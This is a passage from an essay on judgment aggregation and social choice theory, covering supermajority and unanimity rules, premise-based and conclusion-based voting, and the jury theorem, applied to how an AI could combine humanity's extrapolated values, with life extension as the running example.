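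For k = 2 the formula gives an ordinary majority. For k = 3, as in the contract case and the life-extension example, the group needs more than two thirds. If a conclusion depends on nine separate reasons, those reasons and the denial of the conclusion form a minimal inconsistent set of ten, so the group needs more than 90 per cent. The only condition the rule fails is completeness. It still treats all members and all propositions alike, judges each proposition separately, and works for every profile.

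In the example of the three camps on longer lives, exactly two thirds of the population accept p, two thirds accept q and two thirds accept not-c. If acceptance required *at least* two thirds, the group would accept all three and contradict itself. Requiring *more than* two thirds avoids the contradiction, but it leaves the group with no view on p, q or c, because none of the three claims has enough support and only a third of the population accepts each negation.

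A slightly different population gives a stranger result.

| Share of the population | p | q | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | yes | yes | yes |
| 30 per cent | yes | no | no |
| 30 per cent | no | yes | no |
| Total support | 70 per cent | 70 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Collective view | accepted | accepted | none |

Here p and q both pass the threshold, but neither c, with 40 per cent, nor not-c, with 60 per cent, does. The group holds that longer lives are good for those who live them and fair to later generations, and everyone agrees that an AI should extend lives if both of these are true, but the group has no view on whether an AI should extend lives. These positions don't contradict each other, but any AI that could reason would notice that c follows from them. It would have to either act on c and override 60 per cent of the population, or hold p and q while refusing to reason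 from them.

The threshold also rises with the number of connections. If the largest minimal inconsistent set had a thousand members, a judgment would need the support of more than 99.9 per cent of the group. People keep finding new considerations that bear on moral questions, so the designers of an AI could hardly fix the size of this set, k, in advance, and any threshold short of unanimity might turn out to be too low. List suggests that supermajority rules may suit bodies that are used to working by consensus, such as the UN Security Council and the EU's Council of Ministers. The drawback is that a small minority can keep the group from reaching any judgment on a question.

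This imbalance between accepting and rejecting a proposition is hard to remove. List reports a further theorem about groups whose members, too, may lack a view on some questions and may fail to draw conclusions from what they accept. Even then, it seems, a rule can avoid dictatorship only if it makes accepting a proposition harder or easier than rejecting it. Supermajority rules make accepting harder, since the group accepts a proposition only if more than two thirds support it, while one third can block it.

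### From closure to a veto for everyone

We could repair the gap between p, q and c in the table by letting the group stay silent on some questions but requiring it to accept whatever follows from what it has already accepted. Logicians call this *deductive closure*. It seems a modest requirement, much weaker than completeness.

Most of the difficulty remains if the group's judgments must satisfy consistency and closure instead of full collective rationality. On the richly connected agendas of the canonical theorem, the only rules that meet these two requirements along with universal domain, independence and unanimity preservation are *oligarchies*. In an oligarchy, the group accepts exactly those propositions that all members of a fixed set, the oligarchs, accept. Dictatorship is the special case with one oligarch. Gärdenfors proved a result of this kind for a particular class of agendas,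 and Dietrich and List, and Dokow and Holzman, later generalised it.

The proof follows the earlier argument about winning coalitions until the last step, which used completeness to show that only one person belongs to every winning coalition. Without completeness, several people can belong to all of them, and the group is silent on any question where those people disagree.

If everyone has to count equally, the oligarchs must be the whole population, so the group accepts a proposition only when every member does. With an extrapolation base of some eight billion people, the group would accept almost nothing, since one dissenter could keep it from taking a position on any question. The result applies to the life-extension agenda as soon as people also vote on the link between c and its reasons, a link that real populations would surely dispute.

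While the link stays fixed, a group can in theory do better by accepting p, q or c only if everybody accepts it, and otherwise recording "no". This rule is complete, because it always gives an answer. It is also consistent, because everybody accepts c exactly when everybody accepts both p and q. It therefore satisfies collective rationality, anonymity and independence together. This is compatible with the theorems because the rule treats a proposition and its negation differently, and the agenda is not connected richly enough for the canonical theorem to apply.

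The rule heavily favours "no". Under it, the group of three camps answers "no" to all three questions, and so commits itself to the view that longer lives are not good for those who live them, which two thirds of its members reject. A single doubter would have been enough to produce the same result. Staying silent would at least have reflected the disagreement.

Designers also cannot choose the default simply by asking which answer is safer. Pettit's employees, for example, will introduce a clocking-in system if *either* of two reasons holds. Suppose that half of them accept only the first reason and half only the second. Everybody wants the system, but neither reason has unanimous support, so the rule records "yes" on the system and "no" on both reasons, which is a contradiction. To stay consistent, the group would have to reverse the default and record "yes" unless everybody said no. One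 employee who accepted one reason could then bring in the system against the wishes of all the others. Such a unanimity rule must default to refusal if an action needs several reasons, and to action if any one reason is enough.

Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, reached a related result from moral philosophy. He examined ideal-advisor theories, according to which one thing is morally better than another because a community of suitably idealized people would prefer it. These people must be rational, well informed and impartial, so they are much like extrapolated humankind. Adler thinks it reasonable to expect that they might still disagree, and he asked what would then be morally better or worse.

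His theorem concerns rankings of options and not yes-or-no judgments. Each advisor's ranking must be transitive, so that a person who ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z also ranks x at least as high as z. But advisors may leave some options unranked against each other, and so may the moral ranking that results from combining their views. He asks for four things:

- If every advisor strictly prefers x to y, then x is better than y.
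- If every advisor ranks x at least as high as y, then x is at least as good as y.
- All advisors count equally.
- The comparison between x and y depends only on how the advisors compare those two.

When there are more than two options and the advisors might have any combination of rankings, exactly one rule satisfies all four conditions. Adler calls it the Unanimity Rule. Under this rule, x is at least as good as y if and only if every advisor ranks x at least as high as y. Arrow's theorem led to a dictator because Arrow required a complete collective ranking, and dropping that requirement gives every advisor a veto instead.

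If one advisor strictly prefers extending lives and another strictly prefers leaving them as they are, neither option is better under the Unanimity Rule. They are not equally good either. If they were, a small improvement to one of them that every advisor welcomed would make it better than the other. Under the Unanimity Rule it might not, because one advisor may still prefer the other option, leaving the two impossible to compare. This also differs from recording "no", because the rule gives no verdict against extending lives. An AI that followed it would have no moral ranking of the two options to act on.

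The weak point is the assumption that any combination of rankings is possible. Adler himself gives a case where this looks absurd. Three options differ only in whether they involve torturing no babies, ten babies or 100,000, and it is hard to believe that any ideal advisor would rank the last first. The assumption looks more plausible for a choice between options that inflict physical injury, loss of liberty, or pain and suffering. Where the range of rankings is narrow enough, majority voting can meet all four conditions. But suppose we also require the same pattern of rankings to give the same result whatever the options are. Then, if every set of options has a counterpart of the same size on which any combination of rankings is possible, the Unanimity Rule governs all choices among more than two options, including the easy ones. Adler thinks the rule may treat too many options as incomparable,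 and suggests that this might be a reason to give up independence.

### Yudkowsky's rules for acting and holding back

Under the proposal that an AI should follow humanity's extrapolated volition, the AI would act only where there is enough agreement, so the group can stay silent on some questions without everyone having a veto. In a clarification quoted on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, Yudkowsky says he never assumed that people's volitions would agree. He says that where they diverge, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself", which means keeping acceptable options available.

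Coherence in Yudkowsky's sense rises as more people actively agree and falls as more actively disagree, but he sets no fixed percentage. It also rises when people hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, and opposition counts for less when it is muddled, his word for self-contradictory. A firm 10 per cent may therefore outweigh a muddled 60 per cent. He adds that it should be easier to counter this sort of agreement than to create it.

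The required amount of agreement also depends on what the AI would do with it. Steering humanity into one narrow range of futures takes more consensus than keeping it out of one. In Yudkowsky's deliberately silly example, there is an 80 per cent probability that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

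Arbital applies the same idea to a case where people agree that they do not want a runaway machine to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the destruction and leave the toppings alone. Taking into account how strongly people hold their preferences also protects minorities. Most of humanity would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it.

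These rules are more sensible than a bare threshold in several ways, but they do not guarantee consistency. The supermajority rule does, because its threshold is based on the size of the largest contradiction in the agenda. Yudkowsky's standard is not tied to the agenda in this way, so it does not prevent inconsistency in cases like that of the workers with ten conditions.

The lower standard for prevention can itself create contradictions. Suppose there are only three possible futures, in which everyone gets a longer life, nobody does, or only those who ask for one do. A different third of the population favours each future and objects to the other two, so each future has two thirds of the population against it. If that were enough for prevention, the AI would have to prevent all three. Because one of them must happen, these three instructions form a minimal inconsistent set. If the remaining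 third's support for each future were enough to keep the AI from preventing it, the AI would have no instruction about any of the three, though one would still happen.

Two days after writing the rules down, Yudkowsky had second thoughts. He had been confusing a pleasant world to live in while humanity grows up with the starting arrangement that lets humanity choose what comes next. Rules that require broad agreement before anything changes may suit the pleasant world, but in the starting arrangement they produce what he calls "inertial mud", because humanity may never agree enough to make a large leap away from what the programmers set up. Compromise is especially hard to escape, since people would have to compromise on how to get rid of it. He therefore suggested that a strong enough win might be allowed to rewrite the starting arrangement entirely, and he kept his rules on agreement out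 of that arrangement unless they could avoid this inertia.

The worry also concerns equality. Yudkowsky wanted the programmers to have no larger vote than anyone else. But if their first design stays in force whenever humanity disagrees about replacing it, their choices count for more than other people's on the disputed questions.

### When doing nothing has effects

A group's silence on pizza toppings is nearly neutral, because people can choose for themselves and one person's choice makes little difference to another's. Silence on longer lives is plainly not neutral, because people die while the group is silent. Yudkowsky describes ageing and death as one of the "background rules" of the present world, and as the diametric opposite of what he would prefer. An AI that has no view on c and therefore leaves lives as they are keeps that rule in force. For anyone who dies in the meantime, the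 result is the same as if the population had firmly rejected c.

Kornhauser and Sager show how general this is with a committee of three policymakers who must decide on radical cuts in car emissions. All three agree that the cuts are right if and only if present technology would cause dangerous warming and no new technology will arrive to prevent it. The first policymaker accepts both points and supports the cuts. The second rejects only the point about new technology, and the third rejects only the point about warming, so both oppose the cuts. If the committee accepted only what more than two thirds of its members accept, it would have no view on the warming, the new technology or the cuts. Cars would go on emitting as before, which is what opponents of the cuts want.

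Yudkowsky claims at one point that holding back is harmless, because until the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion, one can always say "No" and humanity will be "no worse off than before". But that standard is generous, since what matters is whether people will fare worse than they would have if the AI had acted. His other remarks suggest that he knows this. He would let the programmers try at least three versions of the proposal, and he thinks that going on after that might be better than giving up and letting humanity perish.

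A bias towards inaction still has some merit, because a powerful AI can make mistakes that nobody can undo, and people may come to agree while it waits. These reasons support delay when it keeps options open, as Yudkowsky intends, but they are much weaker when delay closes options, as it does for people who are old now. Letting each person choose does not help much either. Those who reject q think that longer lives are unfair to later generations, and those generations would bear the consequences of other people's choices.

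Arbital does not require silence when someone needs an answer. If two people want juice and no available kind suits both, the helper should find a kind that one of them likes and the other does not much mind, and "flip a coin or something" to decide who wins. This seems right, but it adds another rule for cases where people disagree. If the questions that cannot wait are connected, that rule has to answer all of them consistently, which brings back the requirement of completeness.

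How much the group gains by staying silent therefore depends on the question. An AI can act without a collective view on whether longer lives are good or fair, but it must either extend lives or not. Collective views can also be inconsistent when they concern only actions. Suppose everyone agrees that the AI can do any two of three things, but not all three: extend lives, keep the population from growing, and leave births unrestricted. If each third of the people rejects a different policy and accepts the other two, two thirds of the people support each policy. A rule that requires more than two thirds would accept none of them, but something would still happen to lifespans, births and the size of the population, and the designers' choice of default would help determine what.

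## How do premise-based and conclusion-based procedures differ?

Even if people never agree about p and q, either of the two procedures that courts use would give an AI an answer on c. List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, sets them out side by side. Under the premise-based procedure, a group proceeds in three steps:

1. The members settle which propositions are the premises and what link ties them to the conclusion.
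2. They take a majority vote on each premise.
3. They apply the link to the results, and whatever follows is the group's conclusion. Nobody votes on the conclusion itself.

Under the conclusion-based procedure, the members reason individually and then vote on the conclusion. The group adopts the majority's answer and takes no view on the premises.

The three camps on longer lives get opposite answers from the two procedures.

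| | p | q | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | yes, by vote | yes, by vote | yes, derived |
| Conclusion-based | no view | no view | no, by vote |

Both results are consistent, but each procedure has a drawback. The premise-based procedure ignores what people think about c, so it violates independence on that question. The conclusion-based procedure restricts the agenda to c and leaves the premises undecided. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) says that leaving them undecided may be tolerable in law but is unacceptable in a general method, and that researchers have hardly studied the conclusion-based procedure for this reason.

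When a conclusion requires every premise, as c does, the two procedures can disagree in only one direction. Anyone who accepts c also accepts p and q, so a majority for c guarantees a majority for each premise. The premise-based procedure therefore yields a yes whenever the conclusion-based one does, and sometimes when it does not. When any single reason is enough, as in Pettit's case of the clocking-in system, the premise-based procedure yields a yes less often, so neither procedure is always the more cautious one.

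### Should a group give its reasons?

Pettit points out that the ideal of deliberative democracy, in which citizens decide by reasoning together in public, does not settle which procedure to use. Citizens could debate the premises and then each vote on the conclusion, or vote on the premises and let those results determine the conclusion. His demand that groups "collectivize reason" favours voting on the premises.

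List develops this demand into what he calls the comprehensive deliberative account. A group, like a person, should be able to defend its actions when someone challenges them. A majority may want something out of a passing passion, and if it never has to adopt a reason, the people who lose have no reasoning to argue against.

The minimal liberal account is at the other extreme. List bases it on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of "incompletely theorized" agreements, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Sunstein meant this for judges, and in politics he favours public deliberation. On the minimal liberal account, a group that agrees on an action doesn't need a shared reason, will often fail to find one, and may do harm by looking. List imagines a legislature whose members all want to protect a natural habitat. If the law's stated purpose were to respect God's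 creation, an atheist who would happily have voted for the protection might take offence.

In the habitat example, the premise-based procedure can also reject a conclusion that every legislator supports. Suppose one third of the legislators want to protect the habitat for scientific reasons only, one third for religious reasons only and one third for economic reasons only. A majority rejects each reason, so the procedure leaves the habitat unprotected. *Collectivizing Public Reason* describes the opposite difficulty. The people of Belgium vote for a common currency, but the country's three regions do so for three different reasons, and a majority of regions rejects each one. The Belgian representatives then cannot tell the neighbouring countries why their people want the currency.

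One reply, from *Collectivizing Public Reason*, is that a group that must explain its decision has to agree on the reasons for it, but not on the reasons for those reasons. For instance, members could agree that longer lives are unfair to the young while holding different theories of fairness.

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed another compromise, which List describes as admitting only some reasons to the public agenda. The agenda includes reasons that people with different worldviews could share and excludes metaphysical ones. In the life-extension example, fairness to later generations looks like a public reason, while p depends on what makes a life good and might stay private. But if the population votes only on q and c, accepting q and rejecting c, the agreed link implies that p is false. This commits the population to a view of the good life that two thirds of its members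 reject.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes a related case for openness in AI, arguing that when people's values conflict, deliberation should show the conflict and not smooth it over. Neither procedure does this well. An AI that used the premise-based procedure would justify its action by saying that longer lives are both good and fair, which only a third of the population believes. The conclusion-based procedure gives no justification. But an AI could publish the votes on p, q and c under either procedure, and dissenters would then know what to contest. Publishing the votes can't guide later decisions, however. A group that has accepted q can apply it to the next question about the young and the old, and this seems a better argument than openness for the premise-based procedure.

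### When everyone rejects the conclusion

In List and Pettit's workplace example with three conditions, voting on the reasons led to a decision that no worker supported. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, gives the same pattern of views to three judges. They must award damages if and only if the defendant had a duty of care, behaved negligently and thereby caused the damage.

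| | Duty? | Negligence? | Cause? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

The judges accept each premise by two votes to one, so the premise-based procedure awards damages, although all three think the defendant owes nothing. Nehring calls this the Paretian dilemma, after the Pareto principle in economics, that a group should choose one outcome over another if everyone prefers it. Overruling a majority for the sake of good reasons may be defensible, but overruling everyone is much harder to defend.

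In this case, requiring more than two thirds support for each premise solves the problem, as long as the court treats any premise that falls short as rejected. The problem returns when the link between the premises and the conclusion is slightly more complicated. Suppose an AI should offer a treatment that lengthens life if the treatment passes at least two of four tests: safety, effectiveness, affordability and reversibility. Suppose also that there are two populations, each divided into three equal camps.

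- In one, everyone thinks the treatment is safe, and each camp thinks it also passes one of the other three tests, a different one for each camp. Everyone wants the AI to offer it.
- In the other, nobody thinks it is safe, and each camp again thinks it passes a different one of the other three tests. Everyone counts one test passed and opposes the offer.

Effectiveness, affordability and reversibility each have the support of one third in both populations. If one third is not enough to accept a test, the group in the first population accepts only safety and refuses a treatment that everyone wants. If one third is enough, the group in the second population accepts three tests and offers a treatment that everyone opposes. No common threshold works for both. Nehring proves something more general. When a decision requires at least two of four or more premises, but not all of them, every rule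 that judges the premises separately will overrule a unanimous verdict for some profile, unless it is a dictatorship. (He assumes that the rule respects unanimity on each premise and that extra support never counts against a premise.)

He thinks that whether this is a fault depends on what the members have to do with the outcome. Two partners consider an investment that will repay ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. One partner puts the chances of the two events at 90 and 10 per cent, and the other puts them at 10 and 90. Each concludes that the investment has a 9 per cent chance of success and would turn it down. But if they average their estimates for each event, they get 50 per cent for both, which gives the investment a 25 per cent chance, so they should invest.

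The partners have told each other everything they know and still disagree. Nehring thinks they should decline because the money is their own, which makes this a case of *shared self-interest*. A paternalist could argue that 25 per cent is the more reasonable estimate and that both partners are wrong. Nehring replies that disagreement alone does not prove that anyone is irrational, and that people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs.

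Now suppose the two are trustees who manage a fund for a child, which is a case of *shared responsibility*. The trustees' own wishes no longer count, and their opinions matter only as evidence of what would be best for the child. If the two events are independent, the trustees' estimates for each event contain all of that evidence. Their shared verdict against investing adds none, because it results from each trustee happening to be optimistic about one event and pessimistic about the other.

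Similarly, if two of the judges had accepted all three premises and the third had rejected all three, the vote on each premise would still have been two to one, but two judges would have favoured damages. When the premises are separate matters, it is hard to see why the court's decision should depend on which judge holds which combination of views. Nehring concludes that a group with a shared responsibility may rightly overrule its members' unanimous verdict. He admits that this is odd, because a trustee deciding alone should follow their own estimate and decline.

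A choice of values for an AI has features of both. The decision on c would affect how long people live, so everyone in the extrapolation base has a personal stake in it. Later generations also have a stake but no vote, and the living are more like trustees when they judge q. Nehring leaves such mixed cases open. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that the norms built into an AI may give some people illegitimate authority over others. If an AI extended lives against the wishes of everyone alive, the authority for doing so could come only from the people who had chosen the premises and the link.

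The argument about trustees also assumes that the premises contain all the relevant evidence. This is plausible for two unrelated events but much less so for moral questions. As Kornhauser and Sager observed, a person may be more certain that a law is unjust than of any principle that explains why. If everybody rejected longer lives, they might be responding to a consideration that the premises left out. A unanimous "no" should at least make the AI wait until someone has checked the premises, even when the decision affects later generations.

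### Who decides what counts as a premise?

So far p and q have been the premises and c the conclusion. The same population gives other answers if someone chooses differently.

| Premises | Votes on them | What follows | Extend lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | yes, yes | c | yes |
| p and c | yes, no | not-q | no |
| q and c | yes, no | not-p | no |
| p, q and c | yes, yes, no | the link is false | no |

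In the last row, the group derives its view of the link from its other answers, so it rejects a link that every member accepts. *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2010) gives the corresponding example for the contract case, where the court would reject a legal rule that all three judges accept.

People do reason from c as a premise, odd as that may look. Someone who is certain both that longer lives are good and that an AI should not extend them may conclude that longer lives must be unfair. Cariani (2013), in *Aggregating with Reason(s)*, describes a similar case in which a university is deciding whether to start a basketball programme, start a volleyball programme and buy a new gym, which it will need if it starts both. One administrator wants both teams and therefore supports buying the gym. Another wants basketball but no new gym, and therefore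 opposes volleyball. No single list of premises fits both administrators, and even people who agree on every proposition can differ about which ones support which.

Cariani adds that the same votes can deserve more or less trust depending on the reasons behind them. Two stockbrokers both expect a portfolio split equally between two companies to gain 5 per cent. One expects the first company to rise by 10 per cent and the second to break even, while the other expects the reverse. In another case, two people see a small figure in the distance and agree that it is a child, though one thinks it is a boy and the other a girl. The stockbrokers' agreement looks like a coincidence, since each rejects the other's grounds, but the agreement about the child looks sound, because both people are relying on the figure's size and speed.

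Cariani therefore proposes recording each member's reasons along with their judgments. Under one of his rules, a group accepts a proposition if the largest set of members who accept it for the same reasons outnumbers the members who reject it. The rule needs no fixed list of premises, and it respects unanimous agreement on every proposition. But its results can be inconsistent, and raising the threshold to prevent this leaves more questions open. Even without the higher threshold, the rule leaves c open in the life-extension example, because the opponents of c split into two camps with different reasons, and neither camp is larger than the third of the population that accepts c.

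People may also disagree about how the reasons bear on the conclusion. Cariani reports that in 2008 Miller studied groups whose members each have their own rule for settling the conclusion, and extended some of the impossibility results to them. Dietrich and Mongin's theorem is also relevant, because it allows the link between reasons and conclusion to be a premise.

Dietrich and Mongin allow any propositions on the agenda to be premises, provided that their negations are premises too. They then require two things of the group. It must decide each premise only by the members' judgments on that premise, and it must accept every proposition that all members accept, whether or not it is a premise. Three kinds of connection turn out to matter:

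- Some minimal inconsistent set on the agenda contains at least three premises.
- Some minimal inconsistent set becomes consistent when we negate an even number of the premises in it.
- A chain of conditional entailments leads from every premise to every other, passing only through premises, though each step may use other propositions on the agenda.

If all three hold and the group's judgments must be consistent and complete, one member dictates the group's judgments on all the premises. If the group may leave questions open but must accept whatever follows from its judgments, the result is an oligarchy on the premises. In groups of three or more, some other rule is possible if any of the connections is missing. When the premises settle every other question on the agenda, the dictator on the premises decides those questions too.

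The proof adapts the argument about winning coalitions, which required independence for all propositions. Here only the premises must satisfy independence, and the group may decide the other propositions in any way that respects unanimity. This is enough because the proof can use profiles in which everyone accepts the non-premises it needs. By unanimity, the group must then accept them too, and they link the premises logically just as they would if the group had voted on them.

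When people agree on the link and p and q are the only premises, there are too few premises to meet the first condition, and majority voting works. When they agree on the link and there are three required premises, the first two conditions hold but the third fails, because rejecting one premise doesn't affect the others. The higher threshold can therefore be used in the case of the three judges. If people vote on the link as well as on p and q, all three conditions hold, and the three premises together determine c.

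| | p | q | Link | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | yes | yes | no | no |
| Second third | yes | no | yes | no |
| Last third | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

The first third of this new population thinks that longer lives are both good and fair but denies that this is enough for an AI to extend them. Majorities accept p, q and the link, which together require the AI to extend lives, yet everyone thinks it should not. By the theorem, no higher threshold or other adjustment will help, as long as the group judges the three premises separately and its views are consistent and complete. Every rule that meets these conditions either has a dictator or overrules a unanimous judgment for some profile of individual judgments.

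Dietrich and Mongin find that some rules without a dictator become possible if the word "if" has its everyday meaning instead of the one in standard logic, because the chain of entailments can then break. Even then, ordinary majority voting on the premises can still fail. A simpler solution is for the AI's designers to set the link between the premises and the conclusion themselves. But whether goodness and fairness are enough to justify extending lives is a moral question, and the designers would be deciding it instead of the population.

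### Voting against one's own opinion

The premise-based procedure can also give people a reason to misreport their views. List, drawing on joint work with Dietrich, gives the example of a committee that will grant a lecturer tenure if and only if both her teaching and her research are excellent. The three members split as the judges in the contract case did, so an honest vote on the two premises gives her tenure even though two members oppose it. The member who admires only her teaching can prevent this by claiming that it is poor, which defeats that premise by two votes to one. The member who admires only her research can do the same with the research premise. Under the conclusion-based procedure, no one can gain by lying, because people vote only on the conclusion and a false answer can only help the other side.

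If all members care mainly about the conclusion, each does best to vote for every premise when they favour tenure and against every premise when they don't. The premise-based procedure then always gives the same decision as the conclusion-based procedure would with honest votes. People who care more about the group's reasons than about its decision have no motive to misreport their judgments. But Dietrich and List proved that no rule can remove every opportunity for strategic misreporting if it works for every profile, counts everyone equally, respects unanimity and always gives consistent and complete judgments on both the premises and the conclusion.

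List suggests that open discussion may help, because liars risk exposure and people who talk to one another tend to become more cooperative. *Collectivizing Public Reason* goes further and treats some voting against one's own opinion as desirable. It favours Pettit's "straw vote" procedure, in which members vote provisionally on everything and, if the results conflict, discuss them and vote again. The three Belgian regions could agree to endorse one of their reasons for the sake of the currency they all want. They would then have a reason to give their neighbours, but at least one region would have to profess a reason it did not believe, which seems a poor way to satisfy a demand for honest justification.

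Manipulation matters less when a system predicts people's judgments, provided it predicts what they would *believe* about p rather than how they would *vote* on it. The second camp in the life-extension example accepts p but opposes extending lives. If its members knew the procedure and cared mostly about c, they would vote against p, and a system that correctly predicted their votes would reproduce these false votes and reach the conclusion-based result. People could still say and do things to mislead a system that predicts beliefs, but they would have to deceive it about what they would think if they were better informed, which is harder than casting a false vote. The system's designers could influence the result more easily, by choosing the premises.

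### Combining principles or combining verdicts

When applied to extrapolated volitions, the two procedures combine people's views at different stages. A premise-based system would extrapolate each person's views on general questions such as p and q, combine them into one set of principles, and do the rest of the reasoning itself. A conclusion-based system would follow each person's reasoning through to what that person would want done, then combine some eight billion verdicts. In current AI training, written lists of principles roughly correspond to the premise-based procedure, and people's choices between two answers to the conclusion-based one. Yudkowsky's test of strong agreement could apply at either stage, and the results might be very different.

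It is not obvious whether people would agree more on premises or on conclusions. Sunstein's judges agree on an outcome but differ about the reasons. In a passage that Cariani quotes, he also describes the reverse: people know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, and they favour racial equality but are divided over affirmative action. In these cases, a system that combined principles would start from agreement, but it would then need a way to determine what those principles implied about abortion and affirmative action, where people are divided.

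Combining principles would let the AI apply them to situations nobody had thought about and explain what it did. But the result would depend on someone's list of premises and, unless people agreed on the link between premises and verdict, on someone's view of that link. It might also lead to actions that everyone would reject. Combining verdicts avoids these problems for a single decision, because each person can use their own premises and link. However, the AI would need new predictions for every new decision, and the decisions would still have to be consistent with one another. An AI that combined only verdicts could still face a discursive dilemma over longer lives, a stable population and unrestricted births.

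## Which of the two procedures is more often right, if there is a right answer?

If there is a fact about whether longer lives are good and fair, people's judgments could be evidence about it, as the opinions of Nehring's trustees were. We can then compare the two procedures by how often each gives the right answer.

The comparison starts from a theorem that Condorcet also published in 1785, now called the jury theorem. It applies when an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question and each independently has the same chance r, greater than one half, of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. In a large group, the share of people who are right settles close to r, so if r is 0.6, about 60 per cent vote correctly, which is enough for a majority. If r is below one half, the majority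 in a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

Let M be the chance that a majority of n people is right. It is the sum of C(n, k) rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n.

### When both premises are true

In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) apply the theorem to connected propositions. Suppose each person has the same probability r of being right about p as about q, and all these judgments are independent, both between people and within each person. Suppose also that p and q are both true, so an AI should extend lives.

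The premise-based procedure reaches this conclusion if a majority accepts p and a majority accepts q, which has probability M². Under the conclusion-based procedure, each person votes for c only if they are right about both premises, which has probability r². With r = 0.6, that is 36 per cent, so a majority will probably reject c, and this becomes more certain as the number of voters grows.

| Group size | Majority right about one premise (M) | Premise-based procedure right about c (M²) | Conclusion-based procedure right about c |
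|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 65% | 42% | 30% |
| 11 | 75% | 57% | 17% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% | 0.2% |

If r is above about 0.71, the point where r² equals one half, a large group is almost certain to be right under either procedure. If r is between 0.5 and 0.71 and both premises are true, the two procedures are almost certain to disagree in a large group, as List (2002) proves in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*.

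The turning point rises with the number of premises, from about 0.79 for three to about 0.93 for ten, because each person has to be right about all of them. With ten true premises and r = 0.6, a single person would accept the conclusion less than 1 per cent of the time, while 101 people using the premise-based procedure would accept it about 81 per cent of the time.

### When a premise is false

Now suppose p is true and q is false, so an AI should not extend lives. A person accepts c only if they are right about p and wrong about q, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 per cent. Each person therefore has a 76 per cent chance of being right about c, and 101 people who vote on c are almost certain to reject it. The premise-based procedure fails if majorities accept both p and q, which has a probability of M(1 − M), or about 2 per cent, so it is right about 98 per cent of the time. If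 both premises are false, both procedures are right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

The conclusion-based procedure never does worse in these cases, because it accepts c less readily. But a large group with r = 0.6 would reject c under this procedure whether c was true or false. List compares this to a medical test that always comes back negative, which is right about every healthy patient but useless because it misses every sick one.

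Bovens and Rabinowicz combine the cases into one figure, weighting each by how likely it was before anyone voted. If the two premises are independent and each is as likely to be true as false, a group of 101 people with r = 0.6 is right about 98 per cent of the time under the premise-based procedure and 75 per cent under the conclusion-based one. The premise-based procedure is right more often in most such comparisons, but the conclusion-based one tends to do better when the group is small, its members are not very reliable and the premises are unlikely to be true.

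That advantage can be misleading. Suppose a committee of three, again with r = 0.6, decides on tenure for lecturers. One candidate in five teaches well enough and one in five does good enough research, independently of each other, so one in 25 meets both requirements for tenure. The committee will be right about 88 per cent of the time if it votes on the conclusion and 82 per cent if it votes on the premises. But it would be right 96 per cent of the time if it rejected every candidate. List therefore prefers to consider separately how often a procedure accepts a true conclusion and how often it rejects a false one.

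In *The doctrinal paradox*, Alabert and Farré (2018) compare the corresponding error rates and add a third rule, under which a group accepts c if the people who accept both premises outnumber those who reject p and also outnumber those who reject q. If three people out of seven accept both premises, two accept only p and two accept only q, this rule accepts c, although the other four people oppose it. When wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting c count equally, the premise-based procedure is the best of the three for every group size and every r between 0.5 and 1. When one error counts for more, any of the three can be best.

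It is not obvious which error would be worse in the case of longer lives. Wrongly extending lives would burden later generations, and wrongly refusing would deprive people of years of life. But even someone who feared the first error much more would have little reason to use the conclusion-based procedure for a large population with r = 0.6, since it would reject c however strong the case for it. A higher threshold for the premises would be a better safeguard. In such a population, a true premise would get about 60 per cent of the votes and a false one about 40 per cent, so a threshold of 55 per cent would separate them well. A threshold of two thirds would be too high, because even true premises would fail.

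### Right for the right reasons

A committee can reach the right decision for the wrong reasons. Suppose a candidate is a good teacher but her research is weak. The committee might turn her down because most members think that her research is good and her teaching poor. Bovens and Rabinowicz's *Democracy and Argument*, a shorter presentation of the comparison, distinguishes being right from being right for the right reasons, which requires being right about both premises.

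The premise-based procedure is right for the right reasons with probability M², whichever premises are true. For 101 people with r = 0.6, that is about 96 per cent. For the conclusion-based procedure, Bovens and Rabinowicz require that more than half the members each be right about both premises, which has a probability of only about 0.2 per cent. So when q is false, the conclusion-based procedure is almost always right about c, but almost never for the right reasons. It can never do better than the premise-based procedure by this standard, because if a majority is right about both premises, that same majority is right about each.

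Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, object that this comparison is unfair. The version of the conclusion-based procedure that Bovens and Rabinowicz use to judge reasons gives no answer unless more than half the members agree on everything, and Bovens and Rabinowicz count every missing answer as a mistake. Hartmann and Sprenger instead compare the premise-based procedure with rules that always give a full answer and are *unbiased*. Under an unbiased rule, if every member reversed their judgment on one premise, the group's judgment on that premise would also reverse, and its judgments on the other premises would stay the same.

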